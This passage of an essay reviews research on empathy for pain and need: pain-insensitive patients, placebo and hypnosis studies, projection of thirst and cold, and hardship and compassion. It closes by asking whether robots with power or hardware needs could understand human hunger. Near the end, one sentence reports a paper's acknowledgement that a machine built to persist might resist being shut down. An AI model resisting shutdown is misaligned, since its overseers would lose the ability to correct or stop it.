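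Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The "pain matrix" in pain-free individuals*. They scanned two people with congenital insensitivity to pain and four controls of similar age while a thin, hard point was pressed into the back of the right hand 24 times, for a second each time. The two pain-free people had a mutation that silences the nerve fibres for pain but leaves touch intact. They felt the point about as strongly as the controls did, rating the sensation at 4.6 out of 10 on average, against 4.4 for the controls. All the controls found it painful, with an average pain rating of 3.2, while the pain-free people reported no pain.

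The two pain-free people's pain matrices responded anyway. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups, either in the whole matrix or in the individual regions they examined. With two people in one group and four in the other, they could have missed quite a large difference. But the argument requires only a clear case of activity without pain, and both pain-free people provided one. Salomons and colleagues interpret the activity as a response to any striking sensation. A picture of a finger in a pair of shears is also striking, whether or not the viewer has ever felt pain.

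Pain can also occur without these regions. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain, but still reported pain, cried out, pulled away and suffered, sometimes more than seemed normal. Opinion has not since moved back towards the older view. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a 2026 review, describes growing evidence that activity in the matrix depends heavily on novelty, expectation and attention.

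A more precise method compares patterns of activity within the regions, since different patterns can occur in the same region. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) found that felt pain and observed pain have different patterns. The pattern for observed pain seems more related to taking someone's perspective than to bodily sensation. This suggests that even ordinary observers, who have felt pain themselves, do not simply re-create it when they see an injury.

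Other researchers have found more overlap. One objection to the work of Krishnan and colleagues is that they encouraged people to take a perspective by telling them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to judge whether someone was suffering. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, gave no such instruction. They trained a computer program to distinguish brain activity during painful and painless pictures. The program could also partly distinguish painful from painless heat using activity in the insula. This test used data from only 11 people.

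People may also differ in how much they share. Some people, though not most, say they consciously feel pain when they see another person hurt. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) reports that these people's activity patterns for their own and others' pain are more alike. Their overall level of activity did not differ from other people's, which is another reason not to rely on it. In rats, there is evidence for sharing at the level of single cells. Christian Keysers and colleagues found cells in the anterior cingulate that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it observes another rat in pain (Sutherland, *Emotional Mirror Neurons Respond to Pain in Self and Others*, 2019).

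Observers who have felt pain therefore probably do share some of the pain they see. Scans can't settle whether people with congenital insensitivity share it too, because the regions would look active either way. Their brains may also process different cues differently. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that injured limbs and pained faces evoke some common patterns of brain activity and some separate ones in ordinary observers. A person could easily be better with one kind of cue than with the other, as Danziger's patients were.

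### Turning down the observer's own pain

Overlap in brain activity is only a correlation. Several groups have tried to show that people use their own pain to empathize. They reduce a person's pain and test whether that person's empathy falls too.

In 2015 Markus Rütgen and his colleagues gave people a placebo and led them to believe it was a painkiller. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) summarize the results in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*. The placebo reduced people's response to their own pain. Compared with a group that had taken no pill, they also gave lower ratings of another person's pain and of how unpleasant it was to witness, and their mid-cingulate and left anterior insula were less active. The drug naltrexone, which blocks the body's own opioids, removed the placebo's effect on responses to both their own pain and the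 other person's. Another research group later obtained similar ratings with real painkillers.

Braboszcz and colleagues hypnotized 20 people, chosen because they were easy to hypnotize, and had to discard the scans of three. An anaesthesiologist suggested to each person that their right hand had gone numb, as if it had been in the snow or belonged to a statue. This raised the temperature at which people reported pain by 1.3 degrees on average. The participants then looked at photographs of hands, some of which were being cut or otherwise hurt. Their only task was to press a button whenever a left hand appeared, so nothing in the instructions encouraged empathy.

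In their normal state, people's insula, amygdala and thalamus responded more to the painful pictures than to the painless ones. Under hypnosis, the pain matrix showed no significant difference between the two kinds of picture. People had not stopped paying attention, because they pressed the button as quickly and accurately as before, and their brains still responded to the rare pictures of left hands and other body parts. The researchers did not ask for ratings during the scan, in case this disturbed the hypnosis, but several people said afterwards that the painful pictures had upset them less.

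The amygdala was the only region in which hypnosis clearly reduced the response both to the person's own pain and to the pictures. Danziger had thought that the amygdala might mirror other people's pain, but Science News reports that his team could not assess it because nearby bone interfered with the scan. The people with congenital insensitivity might therefore have differed from the controls in that region without the team detecting it.

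These experiments are better evidence than overlap alone, but the treatments may have dulled more than pain. The placebo also made unpleasant touch less unpleasant, both when people felt it themselves and when they empathized with someone else, and naltrexone did not block this effect. Real painkillers also reduced empathy for positive emotions. Hypnosis is relaxing, and Braboszcz and colleagues did not test whether it also weakened reactions to upsetting pictures unrelated to pain. A calmer person may respond less to other people's pain even if they don't use their own pain as a model for it.

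If observers do use their own bodies as the model, numbing one hand should make injuries to that hand in other people seem less painful. Hartmann and colleagues, a team that included Rütgen, stated this prediction in advance and tested it. A medical student posing as a doctor rubbed a gel on each person's right hand and called it a powerful local anaesthetic. The experimenters made the lie convincing by secretly giving that hand weaker shocks. They recruited 78 people, excluded 20 on whom the trick did not work and some others for technical reasons, and were left with 45.

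These people looked at pictures of everyday accidents to right and left hands. They rated injuries to right hands as no less painful than injuries to left hands, and the sensory regions of their brains responded no less to them. The anterior insula was more active for right hands. However, an unplanned analysis suggested that the placebo had a general effect on empathy. Reducing someone's own pain may therefore change how bad other people's pain seems to them, without their matching that pain to the same part of their own body.

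Placebos also affect pain differently from congenital insensitivity. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) combined data from many brain-imaging studies and found that placebos hardly affect a measure that tracks the signal from the body. Placebos act mostly through other brain processes. People with congenital insensitivity lack the signal from the body, but their brains can still produce distress. A placebo may weaken something that Danziger's patients still have, which would explain why placebos reduce empathy and congenital insensitivity largely doesn't.

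Losing the ability to feel pain is also different from never having had it. The placebo and hypnosis experiments suggest that people who feel pain rely partly on that ability when they empathize. The experiments don't rule out that people who have never felt pain can empathize by other means, and the patients had had their whole lives to find some.

More pain does not necessarily lead to more empathy either. Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 15 people who had chronic pain after a spinal injury with 15 healthy people. The injured people recognized painful pictures just as accurately but more slowly, taking about 940 milliseconds compared with 790. They also reported less empathic concern, and those who found their own pain most unpleasant reported the least. Their injuries had changed far more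 than how much pain they felt, so pain may not be the cause, but their experience of pain did not come with greater concern for others.

### A familiar pain with an unfamiliar cause

Danziger's patients could see what caused a pain but had never felt the pain itself. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety, in *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?* (2010), studied nearly the reverse case, in which observers who knew pain well had to attribute it to people who felt it from harmless things.

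The researchers told participants about patients with a rare neurological disease who felt pain when softly touched with a cotton bud but felt an injection as a mere touch. A second group of patients had tinnitus, a ringing in the ears, and felt injections and cotton buds as anyone would. The diseases were a cover story, and the photographs showed only hands and arms with a needle or a cotton bud. The researchers asked participants to imagine vividly what the patient in each photograph felt. They scanned 24 people and analysed the results of 23.

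The participants mostly succeeded. After some pictures, they rated the patient's pain, and their ratings followed what the patient was supposed to feel. After others, they saw the patient's face, either pained or neutral, and judged whether the expression fitted.

| What the participant saw | What the patient felt | Wrong answers about the face |
|---|---|---|
| Needle, patient like the observer | Pain | 3% |
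| Needle, patient unlike the observer | No pain | 8.7% |
| Cotton bud, patient like the observer | No pain | 0.6% |
| Cotton bud, patient unlike the observer | Pain | 2.69% |

The participants had probably never felt pain from a cotton bud, yet they recognized it in the unusual patients with very few errors, and answered as quickly as they did for the ordinary patients. They made the most mistakes when a needle went into someone it didn't hurt, and took about 2.1 seconds to answer, compared with 1.6 for a needle that did hurt. They also rated these painless injections as slightly more painful than a cotton bud touching an ordinary patient, although neither caused any pain.

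The percentages come from only a few answers per person, and the difference between them was barely statistically significant. Measured as a ratio, errors rose more for the cotton bud than for the needle. But the slower answers and the mistaken ratings also indicate that the painless needle was the hard case. The participants already had the state they needed for the cotton bud and learned from one sentence when to use it, but for the needle they had to suppress their own reaction.

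The scans fit this interpretation. When a cotton bud hurt an unusual patient, the participants' insula and cingulate responded much as they did when a needle hurt an ordinary one, and no region was measurably more active. When a needle painlessly entered an unusual patient's hand, two regions became more active than for a painless cotton bud. One was the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which helps people distinguish their own point of view from someone else's. The other was the right inferior frontal cortex, which helps them hold back a response, and which was more active in people who described themselves as good at taking others' perspectives. Its activity was also more closely linked to that of the insula and cingulate. Lamm and colleagues think it was restraining the participants' own aversion, though they say such links can't establish causation.

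The insula and cingulate were also more active for the painless needle, as if some of the participants' own aversion remained. The pain matrix responded when participants considered what the patient felt, but not when they looked for flaws in the photographs, such as a needle without a tip, so the sight of a needle alone did not explain the activity. However, the comparisons between conditions used a lenient statistical threshold, so some of the regions may be false positives.

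Another comparison seems to favour self-simulation. The hand area of observers' sensory cortex was more active when they saw a needle hurt an ordinary patient than when they saw a cotton bud hurt an unusual one. Lamm and colleagues suggest that observers share bodily sensations more fully with people whose bodies work like theirs. But the pictures also showed different objects. Hartmann and colleagues later found no sign of this effect when they numbed one hand and kept the type of picture the same.

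The participants' empathic concern depended on what the patient felt, so a painless needle aroused no more concern than a painless cotton bud. But the needle caused them more personal distress, even though they knew it was not hurting anyone, because they were averse to needles themselves.

An observer who had no such aversion would have nothing to suppress. People with congenital insensitivity, or a robot, might therefore be better than most at empathizing with someone whom a needle doesn't hurt, if they were told that it doesn't. Experience can have a similar effect. Lamm and colleagues mention a 2007 study by Cheng and colleagues in which physicians who practised acupuncture saw needles going into people. The physicians' pain matrix did not respond as other people's did. They could feel pain, but they had learned that these needles did little harm.

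### One missing feeling among many

The observers in these studies lack progressively more of what the target has. The participants who saw the cotton buds lacked only the connection between a soft touch and pain. In research Gerrans cites, people born without a limb saw injuries to that limb, and only brain regions associated with emotional empathy responded. They could not map the injury onto their own body, but they had felt pain elsewhere in it. People with congenital insensitivity have no physical pain to draw on, but they have been hungry, frightened and lonely, and many have lost someone they loved. A machine may have had none of these experiences.

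This matters because Danziger thinks his patients empathize by drawing on emotional pain. If they do, they are substituting one bad feeling for another, which only works for someone who has other bad feelings. Having just one may be enough to understand roughly what it is for things to go badly. Or grief may be a good substitute for pain because the two have so much in common in humans, in which case a machine's low battery might be no substitute at all. The patients can't help us decide between these possibilities because they have so many other feelings.

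People who have never felt pain still have human brains. In the cases studied, the defect is in the nerves that carry pain signals from the body, and Gerrans argues that the system that makes injury distressing can work without those signals. A patient who sees a broken wrist may feel ordinary human distress because of what they see and know, without any pain signal. A robot that received no pain signals would not have such a system unless someone built one.

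The patients' good results with words and faces are also hard to extend to a machine. A patient who recognizes a grimace has made the same face when grieving or afraid. The patient may also have learned what pain does to people by watching brothers and sisters fall over, or from a parent who inspected every bruise. Some of this is a learned model, which a machine could acquire from text and film. But we can't tell from the ratings how much the patients relied on this knowledge and how much on their own experience of other kinds of suffering.

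The tasks also didn't give the patients a chance to help anyone. The patients rated pain, reported their emotions and answered questions about how empathic they were. Their normal empathy scores suggest they may well have been moved to help the people in the clips. But to find out whether people who have never felt pain will go to as much trouble to relieve someone else's pain as other people would, researchers would have to give them the chance to relieve it.

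## Using one's own hunger, grief or hardship as a guide to another's

People who have never felt pain recognize it well from words and faces but misjudge the pain of silent falls. Observers who share a target's need may also misjudge it. Suppose a visitor who has skipped lunch sits down beside the woman in the waiting room who has not eaten since yesterday. He knows what hunger is like and is hungry now, but his own hunger may be a poor measure of hers. Another visitor, who once fasted for two days but has just had lunch, has to rely on his memory, which may mislead him in a different way.

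### Judging others while cold or thirsty

In *More Than Skin Deep*, O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012) studied how people who were cold or thirsty judged others. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Empathy Doesn't Extend Across the Political Aisle*, the researchers approached people waiting for a bus in winter in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and those outside in the cold overestimated how much the cold bothered others. In another experiment, people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated how much thirst bothered others.

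This is egocentric projection, the error that the observer with back pain made about someone carrying a heavy box. Let x again be the situation, let n be how strong the need is at that moment, and suppose that both people respond in the same way, f(x, n). An observer who judges by her own present state attributes f(x, n₁) to a target whose response is really f(x, n₂), and her error is

f(x, n₁) − f(x, n₂).

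Suppose two colleagues would each rate a glass of water at 9 out of 10 when parched and at 3 after a long drink. One is parched from eating salted peanuts, and the other has just drunk a large bottle of water. If the first uses her own thirst to guess her colleague's rating, her guess will be 6 points too high. If both were parched, it would be exactly right. So even when two people share a need, one person's present feelings are a good guide to the other's only if the need is about equally strong in both, as it may well be for two strangers at the same bus stop.

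The Jury Expert's *Polar Opposites* (2012) attributes this projection to people's habit of imagining another's situation by first imagining themselves in it. Van Boven and Loewenstein described the habit in *Social projection of transient drive states* (2003), which dealt with thirst after exercise and judgements about lost hikers. If this explanation is right, an observer who can satisfy her own need should project less. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer found in *Projection of visceral needs* (2017) that people projected thirst more when the researchers had made them very thirsty and had not let them quench it. The visitor who skipped lunch might therefore judge the woman's hunger better after eating, although he would then feel less like her.

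O'Brien and Ellsworth's participants projected their own cold or thirst onto other people, but not onto those they believed held opposing political views. The Jury Expert describes a similar limit in a 2004 study, in which students projected their own preferences, such as a wish for a body piercing, onto students at their own university but not onto students elsewhere.

Democrats and Republicans get cold in the same way, but the participants stopped using themselves as a model because they thought of the other person as different. This may have made some of them more accurate by keeping them from overestimating the other person's need. It would make them less accurate about a political opponent standing next to them in the snow. Whether people simulate someone seems to depend on how similar they think they are to that person, and they can overestimate or underestimate the similarity.

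### Keeping two feelings apart

Feelings unrelated to bodily needs can also affect judgements of other people. Silani and colleagues published experiments on this in 2013, and Claus Lamm, who worked on them, describes the method in the Association for Psychological Science's *'I Feel Your Pain'*. Two people each saw a picture while something touched them. One might see a rose and feel something like a rose, while the other saw a slug and felt something slimy. The person enjoying the rose had to judge how unpleasant the slug was for their partner without letting their own pleasure affect the answer.

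People's own feelings slightly affected their judgements of their partners. The effect grew when the researchers inhibited the right supramarginal gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain previously associated mainly with language. Lamm thinks this region helps people separate their own feelings from other people's. He links the stronger bias in adolescents and elderly people to how the region develops over a lifetime.

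Goldman's procedure requires the observer to quarantine her own beliefs and wishes, and these experiments suggest that the brain has some way to do the same with feelings. The researchers intervened in the region instead of only recording its activity, so their evidence is stronger than a scan alone would provide. The experiments also help explain why the bias was small, since most healthy adults usually correct for much of what they are feeling.

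### Remembering a need that has passed

Someone who has just had lunch is likely to underestimate another person's hunger. People who are not hungry, frightened, tired or in pain underestimate how strongly these states affect behaviour, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. Dieters who have recently eaten, for example, underestimate how much hunger will influence what they choose to eat.

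Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, attribute the gap to the limits of memory. A man may remember that his divorce upset him, and even that he has never been so upset before or since, but he can't bring the feeling back at will. He judges instead by how he feels about the divorce now, when it may hardly upset him. Repetition can mislead people in the same way. Ruttan and colleagues cite 2014 research by Campbell and colleagues, in which people who had heard a joke several times became worse at predicting how funny others would find it. They no longer laughed at the joke themselves and didn't allow for others hearing it for the first time.

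Past experience might still help an observer identify what someone feels, because the observer knows what sort of feelings to expect. Hodges, Kiel and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Giving birth to empathy*. Sixty women watched videotapes of 20 new mothers and responded to them. Twenty of the observers had never been mothers, 20 were pregnant with their first child and 20 had just given birth to their first. The researchers measured the observers' concern for the mothers, how accurately they judged what the mothers had felt, and how much empathy the mothers perceived when they saw the observers' responses.

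Observers whose experience was closer to that of the mothers in the videos expressed more concern, and the mothers perceived more empathy from them. But these observers did not understand the mothers more accurately. Those who had just given birth tended to project their own experiences onto the mothers. A mother might be touched to hear "I know, I never slept either" even if she was troubled mostly by quarrels with her husband and not by lack of sleep.

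An observer therefore can't rely on someone's sense of being understood to tell whether she has identified that person's state correctly. Her own confidence may not help either. *Perspective Taking and Empathy* (2015) reported that people with similar past experience found it easier to take another's perspective, and that this ease explained why they were more confident in their accuracy.

With only 60 observers, Hodges and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, looked for such a benefit in four larger studies with a total of 803 participants. The participants watched videos of women describing real, upsetting experiences, such as a fight with a parent or signs that a partner was cheating. They rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions, including anger, worry and guilt, and the researchers compared these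 ratings with the woman's own. The participants also rated how familiar each experience was to them.

The more familiar people were with an experience, the less accurate they were. This relationship appeared in all four studies, with a combined estimate of −0.37, where zero would mean no relationship. The researchers had expected familiarity to help, as had about four in five participants in the last two studies. Personal distress may be one reason it did not. In the last study, people who knew the experience felt more distress during the video, and those who felt more distress were less accurate. People who knew the experience also felt more empathic concern, which went with slightly better accuracy, but not by enough to make up for the distress.

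These correlations don't establish that experience makes people less accurate. The question about familiarity also counted things that had happened to someone the participant knew. And a participant who tends to choose high numbers might rate every story as familiar and every emotion as strong, which would make experience appear to cause error. In part of the second study, half of the participants rated how they themselves would feel in the woman's situation before they rated her feelings, and the other half did so afterwards. Those who rated themselves first attributed stronger emotions to the women and were less accurate, with an average error score of 19.8 compared with 18.5. The difference is small, but general rating habits are unlikely to explain it, since the researchers chose the order.

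According to Preston and de Waal's perception-action model, observers who have had an experience similar to the target's should have a richer representation of the target's state. The participants who had fought with their own parents may well have had this richer representation, but it came from their own fights. They may have remembered being furious, while the woman in the video was mostly ashamed.

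### When experience makes people kinder, and when it doesn't

The experienced observers in these studies were more concerned about the targets but no better at identifying what the targets felt. Their greater concern agrees with older research. Ruttan and colleagues report that in a 1996 study by Daniel Batson and colleagues, people who read about an adolescent with acne felt more empathy and compassion if they had had acne when they were younger. In a 1994 study by Christy and Voigt, people who had been abused as children were more likely to say they would intervene if they saw a child being abused.

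Ruttan and colleagues wanted to know how people who had endured a hardship would treat someone who, unlike the adolescent with acne, gave up or behaved badly under the strain. They first recruited 54 participants at a "polar plunge" near Chicago in March, where people jump into icy water, and randomly assigned them to answer questions either before their plunge or in the week after it. All of them read about Pat, who had been determined to take the plunge but found the cold too much and left. Those who had already plunged felt less compassion for Pat and more contempt, which averaged 2.98 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.90 among those who had yet to jump.

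One possible explanation for the harsher judgments was that the water had been less cold than people feared. To test this, the researchers gave 135 students a story about an employee who became too tired to finish an unusual memory test. One group had just spent 20 minutes on the same test, memorizing strings of nine digits, and was still tired. Another had taken it a week earlier, and a third had only seen a description of it. If learning that the test was easy made people harsher, the tired students should have been harsh too, but they were the most generous of the three groups.

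The researchers then compared 227 people who were unemployed, had been in the past, or never had been. All read about a man who could not find a job and started selling drugs. In a study of bullying, 323 people read one of three stories about a high-school student. In one he put up with bullying, in another he reacted to it by injuring several students, and in the third he was just as violent but was grieving for a sibling.

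| What the person in the story did | Observers who had never been through it | Observers going through it now | Observers who had been through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed out of the icy plunge (compassion, 1 to 7) | 4.60 | not tested | 3.54 |
| Gave up on the memory test (competence, 0 to 100) | 47.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Sold drugs while unemployed (compassion, 1 to 7) | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Became violent when bullied (compassion, 1 to 7) | 5.43 | not tested | 4.89 |
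| Put up with bullying (compassion, 1 to 7) | 5.68 | not tested | 5.98 |

The people who had been through a hardship were harsher towards someone who failed to cope with the same hardship. Those who had been bullied felt about as much compassion as other people did for a violent student who was grieving, so being bullied had not made them less tolerant of violence in general. They also felt compassion for a bullied student who coped, and rated him more favourably overall than other people did, although the difference in compassion could have been due to chance.

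Ruttan and colleagues explain the harshness by suggesting that people can't recall how bad their own hardship felt but do remember getting through it, and that both make the hardship seem easier than it was. People who had once been unemployed rated unemployment as easier to overcome than the other groups did, and statistical analysis indicated that this partly explained their lack of compassion.

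The studies of the memory test and unemployment mainly compared people who had been through the hardship with a combined group of people still going through it and people who never had. Much of the difference arose because those still going through it were generous. The gap between people with past experience and people with none was smaller, at about 5 points out of 100 for the test and 0.4 of a point for unemployment. The researchers also could not assign anyone to be unemployed. People who found new jobs may have had an easier time than those still looking, so some of them may have correctly remembered that it had not been so hard for them. The plunge and bullying studies provide clearer evidence against experience as a guide, because they directly compare people who had the experience with people who did not, and in the plunge study who had the experience was random.

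The harsh observers seem to have been simulating. A man who was bullied at school and kept his temper can imagine himself in the student's place in the canteen, find that he would have walked away, and conclude that the student could have done so too. Someone who was never bullied has no such experience to judge by, and may more readily believe that the bullying was unbearable. The man's mistake about how hard it was for the student reduces his concern, so identifying a person's state and caring about it are not entirely independent.

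People don't expect this. Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people whether the violent student should seek a lighter punishment from a teacher who had overcome bullying as a teenager or from one who had never been bullied. Ninety-nine chose the teacher who had overcome it, including 42 of the 45 who had been bullied themselves.

### Grief and other emotional pain

A widower might hope that a nurse who had lost her own husband would understand him better than one who had not. *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy* (Yaghoubi Jami, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared 18 students who were still sad about losing someone close to them with 15 who had not had such a loss. The students looked at pictures of strangers in physical pain, in grief or in no pain. After each picture, they rated how much pain the person was in, how much concern they felt, how well they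 could imagine the person's situation and whether they would help.

The bereaved students said they could imagine the grieving people's situation better than the other students did. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much pain they saw, how much concern they felt or how willing they were to help. With only 33 students, the researchers could easily have missed a difference, particularly in willingness to help, where the result was closer to statistical significance.

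The ratings don't show that the bereaved students were right about anyone's grief. Every picture came with a label, such as "psychological pain" for a man standing in a graveyard, so nobody had to work out what kind of state the person was in. The strangers also hadn't described their feelings, so the researchers had nothing to compare the students' answers with. The bereaved students may have understood grief better, or they may only have found it easier to imagine and taken this as a sign that they understood.

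The researchers also recorded the students' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. The bereaved students had a weaker response to pictures of grief at one electrode over the right side of the forehead, about 0.8 to 1.05 seconds after the picture appeared. Yaghoubi Jami and colleagues connect this with cognitive empathy. It could also mean that the bereaved students found the pictures easier to process or were holding back their own sadness, and we can't tell which from one electrode in a small exploratory study.

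A further question is whether observers respond to grief as they respond to bodily pain. If understanding someone's suffering always meant reusing one's own response to pain, a story about a rejected proposal should engage much the same brain regions as a story about a broken ankle. Bruneau, Pluta and Saxe (2012), in *Distinct roles of the 'Shared Pain' and 'Theory of Mind' networks*, scanned 41 people while they read 72 short stories each. In one story about physical pain, Joe broke his ankle playing soccer. In one about emotional pain, John proposed to his girlfriend and she turned him down. Each story had a painless version. In these two, Joe won the ball and John's girlfriend said yes.

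Stories about physical injuries engaged the insula and parts of the cingulate cortex, as pictures of injuries do. Stories about emotional suffering mainly engaged regions towards the front and middle of the brain that people use to think about what others believe and want. In an analysis of the whole brain, only two small areas of the cingulate responded to both kinds of story. In a more sensitive analysis of regions chosen in advance, the thalamus and the anterior mid-cingulate also responded to both, while the left insula responded specifically to physical pain. The pattern was much the same whether people rated the character's suffering or just imagined how the character felt, although imagining produced a stronger response in the insula.

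The scans suggest that readers understood John's disappointment mostly by thinking about his mind, rather than by feeling something like an injury. This makes sense, because being turned down hurts only someone who hoped for a yes, and a reader has to know about the ring in John's pocket to see why he is sitting on a rock looking at it. Readers could still have been simulating John's hopes, since Ana used the same kind of process when she imagined wanting to get to Tom's home. Bruneau and colleagues also did not compare readers who had been through a rejection with readers who had not, so the scans don't show whether a personal history of grief helps.

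### Imagining and finding out

Israelashvili and colleagues tested whether telling observers to think about the target, instead of starting from themselves, would make them more accurate. They told some people to imagine how they would feel in the woman's situation and others to imagine how she felt. In two of the four studies, a third group received no instructions. The instructions made no difference to overall accuracy in any study. In the first two studies, familiarity went with lower accuracy only among people who were trying to imagine how the woman felt. The researchers suggest that these people had trouble attending to her once her story had reminded them of their own. In the last two, familiarity went with lower accuracy regardless of the instructions.

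Israelashvili and colleagues also report experiments by Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in which people told to take another's perspective spent longer on their judgements but were no more accurate. Imagining harder gives a person no new information, so the man who kept his temper at school will imagine himself walking away from the scene in the canteen however many times he replays it.

Information about the target does help. In two other studies that Israelashvili and colleagues cite, people judged emotions from faces more accurately when they knew more about what had caused the emotions. The visitor who skipped lunch could ask the woman how hungry she is. If she says she feels sick and couldn't face food, he will have learned something he wouldn't have guessed from his own hunger, and he could have learned it without being hungry himself.

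### What a shared need improved

None of these studies found that people identified a state better because they had been in it themselves. This result is limited, because most of the targets described their situation. The women in the videos talked for two or three minutes about what had happened to them, which gave even an observer with no experience of their troubles a lot of information. Experience should help most when the target gives few signs, as in the silent falls, but these studies didn't test its effect in such cases.

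Shared experience did more to increase concern. New mothers and people who had had acne felt more concern for others in the same position, and the tired students were the most willing to recommend the exhausted employee for another contract. But the effect reversed when the observer's own hardship was over and the target had failed to cope with the same hardship. The bereaved students showed no such effect. Almost all of this evidence is what people said they felt or would do, since nobody had to give up time or money to help.

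A shared need ought to help most with grasping what a state is like, but these researchers hardly measured that. The closest they came was in people who felt something themselves. Derbyshire, Osborn and Brown (2013), in *Feeling the pain of others is associated with self-other confusion*, showed pictures to 63 people, 20 of whom had very sensitive teeth. When the picture was of someone wincing while eating an ice lolly, these 20 reported feeling pain themselves 40 per cent of the time, nearly always in the teeth, face or head, while people whose teeth were not sensitive never did.

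An ache in one's own teeth can mislead about someone else's, even though it is hard to imagine a closer grasp of a toothache. The people with sensitive teeth also felt pain 19 per cent of the time when the person in the picture was eating the ice lolly without showing pain. They knew what ice can do to a sensitive tooth, and they felt that pain on behalf of someone who may not have had sensitive teeth.

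## Whether power, compute and hardware needs can stand in for human ones

The people with sensitive teeth had the same kind of body as the people in the pictures, but the care robot in the waiting room would have to start from states much less like the target's, such as a low battery or a broken arm. Such states matter very little for an ordinary robot, because someone recharges it or replaces the part.

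### Giving a machine something to lose

According to Science News's account of their 2019 paper, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think feelings exist to guide survival, so a robot has no use for them if its owners keep it wired up, powered and at a comfortable temperature. They proposed instead a robot that has to keep its own internal variables within bounds, as a living body does, and that can come to harm if it fails. A paper cut doesn't matter to a metal robot, but a robot with soft skin and embedded sensors could detect a cut that threatened the parts beneath and start repairing it. Deep learning would connect these inner states with what the robot saw and heard, so it could learn, for instance, that broken glass is associated with cuts.

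Man and Damasio expected such a robot to have an "artificial equivalent of feeling". They reasoned that feelings in animals register how well the body is doing and move the animal to act on it, so a machine state that did both would serve the same function. This doesn't establish that the machine would experience anything. Damasio, quoted in *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain*, said that a robot with sensors for touch and pain is "not the same thing" as one designed to compute some kind of inner experience. When he and Man argued that feeling robots would treat people well, they assumed a robot "already capable of genuine feeling".

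Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a small software system with a computational need. A neural network classified images of handwritten digits. "Ingesting" a digit from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, or how much it changed after each example, and ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, the network calculated how the current digit would change its learning rate, tested on recent images whether the new rate would make it more accurate, and ingested the digit only if it would. When the researchers swapped the labels of two digits as often as once every 100 images, the accuracy of an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate fell almost to chance, while this network kept improving. With stable labels, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network.

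The network's need was mild. In the published pseudocode, the learning rate changes by the effect the network predicted, regardless of which digit it actually saw, so misreading a digit can't harm it. Nothing in the set-up permanently shuts the network down either. Man and colleagues compare it to someone choosing between coffee and beer to stay at the right level of alertness. A machine with a need like this might have a starting point for understanding drowsiness, but hardly for understanding hunger.

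In their 2025 paper on embodiment, Christov-Moore and colleagues also require the agent to be vulnerable and mortal. It is vulnerable because it is part of the world it acts in, which can damage its sensors, its motors and even the process by which it makes decisions. They define mortal as being able to enter a state in which no action makes any difference and from which no outside reset brings it back. Most training simulations lack such states because they restart an agent that fails. To simulate vulnerability, the paper suggests that sensors could blur as energy runs down, motors could weaken with wear, and an agent that was hot or short of energy could have less computation for each step. A robot built this way would see badly and make decisions more slowly when its battery was low, so it would find it harder to reach the charger.

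Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent built to persist to come to care about others. Such an agent has to keep its options open, and other agents can widen those options or close them off. It therefore has a reason to keep reliable partners in working order, and may come to treat them as part of itself. The paper argues for this but doesn't test it in an experiment of its own. A robot would have a reason to look after the technician who replaces its battery, but it is less clear why it would care about a hungry woman who will leave in an hour and never come back. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that a machine built to persist might resist being shut down.

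How much of a predicament people and machines would really share differs from one need to the next.

### Hunger and low charge

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) suggests that a low battery might be analogous to hunger, and hot motors to feeling too hot. The hunger comparison works for stored energy, but a meal gives the woman in the waiting room more than energy. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) points out that organisms take both energy and building blocks from what they consume, and use them to keep remaking their own parts. Charging supplies only energy, so a robot that modelled eating on charging would wrongly expect the woman to stay healthy on sugar alone.

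The set points also differ. A charger can cut out when the robot's battery reaches 100 per cent, but a person has no such cutoff and can keep eating past the point of comfort, a state the robot has never been in.

The robot can read its charge from a gauge at any time, to within a few per cent. Hunger is a much less exact measure of the body's reserves. According to Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, the human brain has to infer the condition of some 30 trillion cells from about 10 million sensory neurons, and it relies on a simplified picture. People eat chocolate even when they are not short of sugar. The woman may feel hungry partly because it is noon and somebody has walked past with soup. If the robot assumes that her hunger tracks her reserves as closely as its low-battery warning tracks its charge, it will often misjudge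 those reserves.

How urgent a need feels to a person also depends on what else is going on. Solms and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who notices a full bladder only when the lecture ends and there is time to deal with it, unless the need becomes acute. The woman might similarly forget her hunger when the doctor calls her name, and remember it in the lift. The urgency of a robot's need for power does not shift in this way if the robot just follows a rule to return to its charger at 20 per cent, though engineers could give it several needs and a way of ranking them.

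The robot and the person differ most when their energy runs out. The robot stops, then resumes when someone plugs it in, though its clock may be wrong. A starving person becomes ill long before she dies, and nobody can revive her afterwards.

### The cost of running out

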